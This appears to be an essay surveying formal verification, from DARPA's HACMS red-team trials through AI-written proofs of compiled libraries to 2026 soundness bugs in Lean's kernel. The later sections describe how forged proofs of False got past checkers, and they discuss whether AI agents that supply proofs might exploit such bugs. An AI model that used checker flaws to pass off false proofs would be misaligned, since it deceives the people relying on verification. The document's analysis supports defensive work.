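From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called HACMS to test whether formal methods could protect vehicles from remote attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks for each round of attacks.

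| Vehicle | What the red team had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Source code and documents | Took control of it in flight |
| Rewritten quadcopter | Source code and documents | Found no way in by radio |
| Quadcopter and helicopter with seL4 | The same, plus administrator access to one part of the onboard computer | Could disrupt that part, but not the flight |

For the rewritten quadcopter, the company Galois designed Ivory, a restricted language that cannot express every computation and compiles to memory-safe C. The quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code after 16 months. Its developers proved that it ignores malformed messages and messages from unauthorised senders, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives.

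This trial provides little evidence about the effect of proof alone, because the developers replaced the quadcopter's processor, operating system and communication software together. The original quadcopter also had no security, so much of the improvement may have come simply from checking who had sent each message.

The trial with seL4 is better evidence. The onboard computer ran flight-critical communications in one partition and Linux with camera software in another, and seL4 kept the two apart. The hackers could run any program they liked inside the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. In one test, they attacked from there during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying. On the helicopter, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new software.

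The hackers' final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits the developers with an "unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also lists vulnerabilities that remained at the end. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, because the specification did not match what people wanted. A ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because its software relied on a poor model of how quickly the vehicle slows down. In other cases, people who weren't experts in a verification tool believed it guaranteed more than it did.

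The organisers had also excluded some attacks, including those that needed physical access and many attacks on communications. Within those limits, the trials are strong evidence that seL4's separation works in a real vehicle. According to DARPA, parts of the US government and the defence and commercial industries have since adopted the tools.

### Verified cryptography in browsers and Python

The most widely used verified code is probably cryptographic. HACL*, a library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere began publishing in 2017, contains algorithms for encrypting, signing and hashing data. The researchers write the algorithms in F*, and a tool translates them into C. Firefox adopted some of this code in 2017, and the Linux kernel later did too. EverCrypt, a larger collection from the same researchers, combines HACL* with verified assembly code and selects the fastest version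 that the processor can run.

The HACL* proofs establish that the code stays within its memory and computes the function that the published standard defines. They also cover timing leaks, which ordinary tests can easily miss. If a program takes a different path when a bit of the secret key is 1, an attacker may be able to learn the key by timing the program. HACL* gives secret numbers a special type. Programmers can add and multiply these numbers, but the type checker rejects code that branches on one or uses it as an array index. Much of the proof against timing leaks comes from this small restriction on the language.

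In 2022 Nicky Mouha found that the reference code for SHA-3, a standard algorithm for fingerprinting data, could write outside its memory on inputs of about four gigabytes. The algorithm's designers had written the code, the error had been there for more than ten years, and Python included a copy. Python's developers then began replacing their fingerprinting code with code from HACL*. By 2025 they had replaced it for all the standard fingerprinting algorithms, using about 15,000 lines of C from HACL*.

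Cryptography is better suited to proof than most software because an algorithm's specification is short, public, and rarely changes once it becomes a standard. One verified copy can also serve millions of users. The first version of HACL* had about 23,000 lines of F* for 7,000 lines of C, a ratio of roughly three to one. The ratio for seL4 was more than 20 to one.

### What makes a proof expensive

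Fisher and colleagues collected figures for eight verified systems. Their figure of 480,000 lines for seL4 includes later additions to the proof, but their figure of 13 person-years excludes the work on those additions, so the table below uses the size of the 2009 proof.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 | 200,000 | 13, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert | 42,000 including proof | | 3 |
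| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 including proof | | Under 5 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
| RockSalt, a checker for untrusted browser code | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| Nucleus, a memory manager | 6,000 including proof | | 0.75 |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 including proof | | 0.5 |
| SHA-256 and HMAC, cryptographic functions | 407 | 14,400 | Not given |

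The amount of proof per line of code ranges from about 9 lines for CertiKOS to 100 for RockSalt. Output per person varies much less, at very roughly 5,000 to 20,000 lines of code and proof per person-year where the figures allow a calculation.

In *Productivity for Proof Engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) used the seL4 group's own records to compare effort with proof size across nine related projects. They found a similar pattern: person-weeks grew in proportion to lines of proof. A manager who could predict the length of a proof could therefore estimate the effort it would take.

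Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, looked for a way to predict how much work a proof will take. They examined 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, from seL4 and two other Isabelle projects, and measured the size of each lemma's statement by counting the definitions it depends on. Proof length grew with roughly the square of this number, so a statement that depends on twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

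If this pattern holds, dividing a program into independent parts should make its proofs much shorter. Suppose ten parts each depend on 10 definitions of their own. The combined length of their proofs is proportional to 10 × 10², or 1,000. If the parts are so entangled that a single statement depends on all 100 definitions, the length is proportional to 100², or 10,000. The actual reduction is smaller, because someone must also prove that the parts work together. The pattern comes from only three projects in one proof assistant, so the exponent may differ elsewhere.

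It does fit the difference between seL4 and CompCert. Fisher and colleagues point out that a compiler divides naturally into passes and that its correctness can be stated briefly, as the requirement that the compiled program behave like the source. A microkernel's functions, by contrast, depend heavily on one another, and a full specification of the kernel is long.

Published successes may make verification look easier than it is. A 1970s project at UCLA to verify a version of Unix spent 5 person-years, finished about 20% of its code proofs, and produced a kernel ten times slower than normal. A later attempt to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V correct ended with a much smaller demonstration program. Skilled people were also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein (2016) still considered proof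 too expensive and hard to maintain over long periods, even after seL4.

### How much of the work was due to totality

None of these projects separately measured the effort spent on termination proofs. For seL4, the breakdown suggests it was small, since tools and invariants account for about three quarters of the proof effort. A kernel is also an easy case, because its designers already avoid long or open-ended computations so that it can quickly return control to the program that called it.

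CompCert is more informative, because Leroy wrote the verified compiler itself in Coq's total language. He had to replace the usual algorithms, which overwrite data in place, with versions that build new trees. Compilation took up to about twice as long as with GCC at its first level of optimisation. Some of the compiler's analyses repeat a step until nothing changes, and proving that such a loop terminates can be awkward. CompCert's source code avoids this proof by using fuel, which here limits the loop to a trillion rounds. If the loop reaches the limit, it reports failure, and the correctness proof covers that case too. The limit doesn't affect users in practice, because nobody waits that long.

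In return, Leroy could prove facts about the compiler directly by induction, without a separate theory of how its code changes memory. The seL4 team had to build such a theory for C and then spend 3 person-years linking their executable specification to the C code. Where the slower style is acceptable, writing a program in a total language may save more proof work than it adds.

The seL4 group later tried to bring this advantage to systems code with Cogent, a language with total functions and no recursion. Its compiler generates C together with an Isabelle proof that the C matches the Cogent program, which automates much of the work that took the seL4 team those 3 person-years. microkerneldude calls this a major step towards verified software that costs no more than ordinary software. But programmers must get loops from a C library that needs its own proof, and they still have to find the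 invariants themselves.

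## How far has AI cut the cost of proof?

By late 2026, AI agents could write proofs in days or weeks that would have taken specialists years. The most striking case in software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which presents proofs about the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. Each line of proof now takes far less human work. The drop in total cost is harder to estimate, because machine-written proofs are much longer than human ones and people still have to decide what to prove.

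These results also weaken the usual case for restricted languages. The engineers behind line 14 and SPARK accepted restrictions largely to make proof practical. If agents can prove properties of ordinary C code, the restrictions need another justification.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Writing a specification for each of 123 libraries would have been a large project in itself. Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification start-up, started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests instead. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of bytes to a piece of software. A tool called a fuzzer runs it over and over with random variations and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for widely used open-source software. For the tank, a fuzz test in C might look like this:

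```c
int fuzz(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  int level = 0;
  for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++) {
    int inflow = data[i] % 3;
    level = step(level, inflow, policy(level));
    assert(level <= 10);
  }
  return 0;
}
```

Each byte supplies an inflow of 0, 1 or 2, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the tank overflows. A fuzzer tries as many blocks of bytes as it has time for. The corresponding theorem is that the program exits normally for every block under 64 MB. The number of such blocks has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. The theorem would cover every run of the tank up to 64 million steps long, or about two years at one step per second.

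EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests of this kind, and that a normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion. What each theorem establishes depends on its test. The tank test includes the safety requirement as an assertion. If a test only passes bytes to a library, the proof rules out these failures, but every answer the library returns could still be wrong.

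According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the tests into specifications, and Anthropic's model Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly small instruction set. Such a proof needs a formal description of what each instruction does to memory and registers, and an invariant for every loop. Finding invariants was the largest part of the work on seL4. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines for the same project, so the count is uncertain by a factor of five or more.

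A false theorem has no proof, so a failed attempt can lead to a bug, as the tank proof led to level 9. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. A fuzzer can miss such bugs for years. If a fault appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, purely random inputs trigger it about once in 18 billion billion attempts. Real fuzzers do better because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the code.

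Claude also proved one result stronger than the absence of crashes, that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

According to OpenNET, the proofs don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading shared library code when a program starts) or malfunctioning hardware. Each theorem covers a library only as the fuzz test calls it, so an application that calls the same functions in a different order gets no guarantee.

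### 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C

One of the libraries, cJSON, reads a common text format for data. Its 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. For seL4, whose proof was written by humans, the ratio was roughly 23 to 1. The two ratios don't measure the same thing, so the 70-fold difference between them doesn't show how much longer AI-written proofs are than human ones.

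The 391 lines are only cJSON's own code, but the theorem covers the whole running program, including the startup code, the memory allocator, and the parts of the C library that cJSON uses. OpenNET gives a typical size of 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If a line of C compiles to about ten instructions, that makes 330 lines of proof per line of C. This rough estimate suggests that the figure of 1,600 is so high mostly because it leaves code out of the count.

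A ratio of 330 is still 14 times that of seL4, even though the cJSON proof establishes a weaker result, that the program doesn't crash. Some of the extra length comes from working on machine code, where one line of C becomes several steps that each need justification.

Another likely reason is that agents have little incentive to be brief. People shorten proofs because they have to type, read and repair them, but a longer proof takes them little extra effort when a machine writes it. For example, Anthropic reports that about 7% of the substantive lines in Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were left over from failed attempts.

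### The same approach on x86 and ARM

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V, since most computers have x86 or ARM processors. Most Linux systems also use glibc, which is more complicated than musl, the C library in Anthropic's proofs. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began working on x86 in mid-September 2026. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof that covers an x86 program's execution from when Linux starts it until it exits.

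Leip's comparison of one small routine shows how much harder this is. The routine compares two pieces of text, and glibc calls it while starting up:

| | musl on RISC-V | glibc on the x86 processor tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 14 | 316 |
| Jumps | 4 | 45 |
| Points where the routine returns | 1 | 12 |

The glibc version is longer because its programmers optimised it by hand for speed. With glibc, even a very simple program runs about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching its own code as it would with musl on RISC-V.

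The theorem allows the program to crash during startup, before its own code begins, but restricts what it may do in that case. It also assumes a specific processor model and no outside interference with the program. Zellic and V12 relied on expert guidance as well as AI models, and they have not yet shown that the method works for hundreds of libraries. They did move the approach to a much harder processor in six weeks.

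Google DeepMind did something similar for ARM, with a more ambitious specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in Signal. One of them is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. To rely on the proof, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description.

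EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review. The work covered a small test program for one-to-one conversations, not the entire Signal library, and excluded key generation. As a check, the team restored two old bugs, and the agents produced machine-checked proofs that each one broke a security theorem. This is some evidence that the theorems rule out real faults.

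### Person-days, tokens and memory

Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) forecast that AI would change the economics of verification. It argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because a checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model can try again. A year later the forecast looks right, but there are few careful measurements of how much AI has saved.

The most useful example comes from a single expert. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used Claude to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The proof has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. The same work was estimated to take five to six months without AI, so by that estimate AI made it about four times as fast. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies needed human insight.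 Working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

The gain would look much larger than fourfold if measured in lines of proof. Sergey's project produced over 1,400 lines per working day, while the seL4 team averaged fewer than 100 per person. A fourfold saving in time is more believable for an expert who stays closely involved, although it depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

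Category, a blockchain developer, is more optimistic. One of its Rocq proofs took four person-weeks to finish by hand in July 2025, and Category now guesses in hindsight that agents might do over 95% of that work.

When agents work mostly on their own, the amount of proof per day is of a different order:

| Project | Lines of proof | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move compiler | 39,000 | 27 working days | 1,400 |
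| Signal | 6.5 million | 4 weeks | 230,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days | 1.2 million |

Fermat's Last Theorem is pure mathematics, but it is the best-documented case of how much computation such a proof takes. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. They produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write), or roughly 460 for each line of the final proof. A line of Lean is usually much shorter than that, so most of the output was reasoning, failed attempts and coordination.

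Rechecking can also take a lot of computing power. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Claude's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which six checkers have accepted, is even larger, at 17.4 million lines according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

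The proofs about software libraries should be easier to recheck, since they concern separate programs and average about 750,000 lines per fuzz test. But software changes every week, whereas a mathematical theorem needs checking only a few times. A team that wants its guarantee to stay current has to repair and recheck the proof after each change, and a longer proof adds to that work every time.

### Success rates in Dafny, Verus and Lean

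If length and computing time now matter more than human labour, the choice of language could still make a large difference. The broadest comparison, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2025), dates from just before the big AI-written proofs. It tested whether AI models given a formal specification could write a program and prove that it meets the specification. The languages were Dafny, Lean and Verus, a tool for proving things about Rust programs.

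| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The gap probably comes more from automation than from what each language forbids. Dafny and Verus pass most proof obligations to an automatic solver. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users often still have to supply hints such as loop invariants, but these are short compared with a full proof. In Lean, the model has to write many of the steps itself. Part of the gap may also come from the problem sets, which differ between the languages.

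These scores went out of date quickly. On the simpler task of getting an existing Dafny program through the verifier, Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year. By November 2026 agents had written millions of lines of successful proof in Lean and Rocq, which don't rely on a solver for most of the proof work, so low success rates are no longer a good reason to avoid such languages. A solver may still save a lot of tokens, but success rates don't measure token use.

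Small, separate tasks also don't measure the work of maintaining a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the vericoding tasks as its main broad test and adds Dalek Bench, where a model has to complete or repair proofs inside an existing Lean project. This is closer to the kind of work that made changes to seL4 take so much effort.

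None of the three languages is ordinary C, so the benchmark can't settle whether to write in a restricted language at all.

### Is a restricted source language still worth its price?

One argument against restricted languages is that nobody is going to rewrite every existing C library in Lean or SPARK, and Anthropic's method doesn't require it. The method also covers more of what runs, because it checks the machine code the compiler produces, whereas a proof about source code depends on the compiler being correct. Keles adds that all languages end up as the same machine instructions, so one formal description of the processor can replace a separate one for each language.

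*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) reports that a fuzzer run on a verified implementation of zlib found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof covered the Lean source but not the runtime. A proof about the whole compiled program would have had to cover both.

But the 630,000 lines for cJSON prove only that the program never reads outside its memory, never crashes and always exits. A parser written in Lean without `partial` or `unsafe` has nearly all of these properties as soon as it compiles, though it can still run out of memory or fail because of a fault in the compiler or runtime. Turner's rules and ordinary type checking ensure these properties, so no agent has to write a proof. For a new program, a total language therefore already provides most of what agents would gain by proving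 the machine code safe from crashes. They could instead put that effort into proving that the program gives the right answers.

Rust, whose compiler enforces most memory rules, offers some evidence for this. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes Autoharness, a tool that goes through a library and sets up a proof for each suitable function, covering every possible input. A solver-based checker called Kani then tries to prove that the function causes no memory errors or similar faults. Of the 16,748 functions set up this way, 11,970 (71%) passed without changes to the source code. These are mostly small functions, and the checks are narrower than a proof about a whole program, so the number isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. It still shows how much can be checked automatically without a language model when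 the source language helps.

A proof about machine code also covers only one build of the program. Compiling the same C for x86 produces different instructions, which need a new proof, and Leip's figures for the text-comparison routine suggest that the new proof can be much harder. A proof about source code applies on any platform with a trusted compiler.

Restricted languages used to mean slower programs and unfamiliar algorithms, and AI is reducing these drawbacks too. Lean-zip, a project led by Kim Morrison, implements a common compression format in Lean with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly optimised the program, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. If an optimisation broke the proof, the agents had to repair the proof before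 the change could be accepted. On 212 MB of test files, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds and a Rust implementation took 5.77. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory, but its speed compares well with that of Leroy's functional compiler, which was up to twice as slow as its conventional rival. The proof also let the agents try risky changes without a person reviewing each one.

Agents can also do much of the rewriting. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude translate C functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of the interpreter, in 613,318 lines including proofs. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The proofs cover the Lean translations, and only tests on tens of thousands of inputs connect each translation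 to the original C. They are therefore weaker than proofs about the interpreter itself, but the translations are readable and the work took about 150 lines per function, including proofs.

People who want a new verifiable language for everyday use mainly emphasize readability. Hansen (2026) argues in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that an AI able to write every proof would not be enough, because working engineers have to know that such proofs are possible and be able to reason about them. Fedorin (2026) agrees in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) find in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. If so, a language that makes specifications easy to read and write becomes more valuable as proof gets easier. This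 argument is based on experience, though, and none of these writers measured how long people take to review the same specification in different languages.

The evidence suggests different approaches for old and new code. For a large C library that millions of people already use, proving the compiled program is now a realistic alternative to rewriting it. A new and fairly small component, such as a controller or a parser, is better written in a restricted language, because the compiler checks many properties with almost no extra effort and agents can write code in the unfamiliar language. A proper test would implement the same program in C, Rust and Lean, prove the same theorem for each, and measure the tokens, checking time and hours of human review required.

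Anthropic's study used both approaches. Claude verified the existing libraries as machine code, but it wrote a new interpreter for part of Python in Rust and verified it with Verus. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and standard Python gave the same result on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs, and that the remaining differences were known edge cases.

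## What must still be trusted once a proof has been checked?

After Lean accepts the theorem about the tank, the safety of the running controller still depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people take it to mean. The kernel must reject invalid proofs. The compiler and runtime must produce machine code that behaves as the definition of `policy` requires. The theorem must state what the engineer wanted, and the world model must match the real tank.

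In 2026 people found faults in Lean's kernel, its runtime and the statements of theorems that Lean had checked. Wrong statements seem the hardest to deal with, because no program can reliably detect them and a smaller language does little to prevent them.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the proof, but it was invalid. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows.

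The error concerned nested types, which are types that appear inside another type in their own definition:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees, which may be empty. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with a temporary copy of the list type made only for trees, and checks the two types together. This went wrong for types with a phantom parameter, an input that none of the type's contents use:

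```lean
inductive Box (α : Type) (label : Nat) where
  | mk : α → Box α label
```

A `Box Tree 5` and a `Box Tree 6` have different types, although each contains just a tree. Suppose the definition of a new type `E` mentions `Box E b`, where `b` is some expression. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* explains how `b` escaped checking:

1. The kernel makes a temporary copy of `Box` for `E`. The copy contains an `E`, but `b` no longer appears in it.
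2. The kernel checks the copy and finds no error.
3. The kernel accepts the definition of `E`, which still contains the unchecked `b`.

In the forged proof, `b` read a field of one record type from a record of an unrelated type. The kernel normally rejects such an expression. Inside an accepted definition, the expression let the proof use a value of one type as a value of another, which was enough to prove `False`. The forgery also used two expressions with the same hash, a short number the kernel uses to look up stored results. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) explains that the shared hash helped the forgery reach the flaw but did not cause it.

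Nanoda did check `b`, but the older version had an unrelated bug. It did not check that a field belonged to the kind of record it was being read from, so it accepted the expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

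Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the kernel bug, because Lean's front end checks `b` before the kernel receives the definition. The forgery used a metaprogram, a program that builds definitions and sends them directly to the kernel. People who check only their own proofs were therefore in little danger. The risk is greater for anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or AI agents. However, Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

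Lean (2026) released a corrected version on 28 July, the same day as the bug report. Brossard (2026) argues in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that if a developer had used earlier Lean proofs as evidence under a standard such as aviation's DO-178C, nobody could rely on them until they were rechecked with the repaired kernel.

### The August bug hunt

Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that summer with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). The notes for Lean version 4.33.0 list five confirmed soundness bugs, including these two (Lean, 2026). Two of the five could get past comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs, unless the user also ran an independent checker.

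Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to search for other ways to prove `False`, and the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026) describe three more.

The first involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so its answer about a and c depended on which comparisons it had already made. A specially built definition used this to get two different answers while the kernel was generating the recursion rule for a new type. As Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains, the rule's type required four arguments, but the rule supplied only three when it ran. Nanoda rejected the resulting proofs.

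Another false proof exploited a bug in the check for whether an expression is a proposition. When the check could not determine this, it should have rejected the expression. Instead it returned "no", which disabled a safeguard against extracting data from proofs. Nanoda accepted this false proof too.

The last bug was in Lean's runtime rather than its logic. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. A proof could push the count past its maximum, so that it wrapped around and the runtime freed memory still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this was enough to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so it was unaffected.

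### Large kernels and termination checkers

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, draws a different lesson from the Collatz episode. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026) criticizes Lean and Rocq for putting too much into their kernels. Set theory and Isabelle's simpler logic start from a few principles, from which users can construct recursive data types and functions. An error in the construction then produces a failed proof instead of a false theorem. Paulson admits that this work is "like breaking rocks" and that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, though few.

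Several of the summer's bugs were in the kernel's code for nested types, which supports the point about size. Breitner has done some of the work of breaking down Lean's data types into simpler ones. A tool called lean-inductive-models rebuilds any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt type follows the same rules.

Paulson's case against independent checkers is weaker. On 30 July he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that Selsam had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda had caught all of them. But researchers had gone looking for these mistakes, so this does not show how often a second checker catches a false theorem that someone believes.

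Termination checkers belong in this argument because Rocq's is part of the kernel. Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to the kernel's handling of recursive functions and pattern matching. In 2013 Daniel Schepler, Maxime Dénès and Arthur Azevedo de Amorim showed that the termination rule contradicted an axiom that many users considered harmless. The axiom makes two statements equal if each implies the other. In outline, their proof was:

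```coq
Inductive T : Prop := I : (False -> T) -> T.

Fixpoint bad (x : T) : False :=
  match x with I f => bad (convert f) end.
```

Here `f` is part of `x`, so a call on `f` would satisfy the rule that a function may call itself only on a part of its input. But `f` has type `False -> T`, not `T`. The axiom makes these two types equal because both are true statements, and `convert` uses that equality to turn `f` into a `T`. The checker still counted the converted value as part of `x`, so it accepted a function that runs forever as a proof of `False`. Rocq's developers tightened the rule.

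A mistake in Lean's termination checker would do less harm. Lean translates recursive functions into simpler terms before the kernel checks them, so if the argument for termination is wrong, the kernel should reject the translation. But the kernel must still generate a correct recursion rule for every data type, and the first of the August bugs was an error in that step.

### Proof checkers with proofs of their own

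Testing and bug hunts can't show that no bugs remain, so Lean's developers turned to verifying the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the first to be finished is con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Each type corresponds to a set, and each value or proof of that type corresponds to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False`. The proof covers both Lean's logic and con-leche's code.

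The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so an undetected bug in the kernel could have let a mistake through. That seems unlikely, since the known bugs needed specially built input. The theorem is about con-leche's Lean source, so Lean's compiler and runtime, which are needed to run it, must also be trusted.

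To reduce that last dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's runtime is unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so a false proof should not pass both checkers. The added safety takes little time. Con-leche executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel and checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. People used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it appeared in November.

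In Lean 4.35.0, one command rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Anyone who uses this command on a current version has good reason to believe that a theorem follows from its definitions. The other layers have had much less scrutiny.

### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results, but none in the verified protocols themselves:

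| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code between the system and its network, disk or clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

In Verdi, for example, a crash while the server was replacing its saved state could destroy data, because the proof assumed that the code for writing to disk worked. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request. One of the tool bugs was worse in principle, since IronFleet's build tool could report success after the prover had crashed. Fonseca and colleagues built a kit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

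The pattern recurred in April 2026 with the verified zlib program in Lean. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* shows how a 156-byte ZIP file triggered the overflow in the runtime. The file's stated data size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. When the program tries to allocate that much memory, the runtime adds a few bytes for its own records, and the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes but lets the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them.

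The theorem would not have covered this file even with a perfect runtime. As slides by de Moura show, it covers only files that the program's own compressor made from less than 1 GB of data, but an attacker can make a file without using that compressor.

Compiled code can also disagree with the definition that people reason about. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide`, a variant of `decide`, runs compiled code to save time. Ilunga used it to combine the two answers and "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction, Fermat's Last Theorem.

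`native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled result is right, and Lean lists this axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. The tank theorem used plain `decide`, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. The valve's behavior does depend on it, because the controller that opens the valve is compiled code. In November 2025, users discussed a compiler error in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). The error was in the compiler, not the kernel, and it appeared even in a function as simple as 0 − x on 64-bit numbers.

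### Does the theorem state what people think it states?

Xena's post on AI-written Lean code proposes four questions to ask before believing a result. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as follows: whether the formal statement matches the claim in prose, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. A computer can answer the last three. When *The Footprint Moved* applied the questions to its own website, six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files, yet 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files proved.

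Xena illustrates the first question with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

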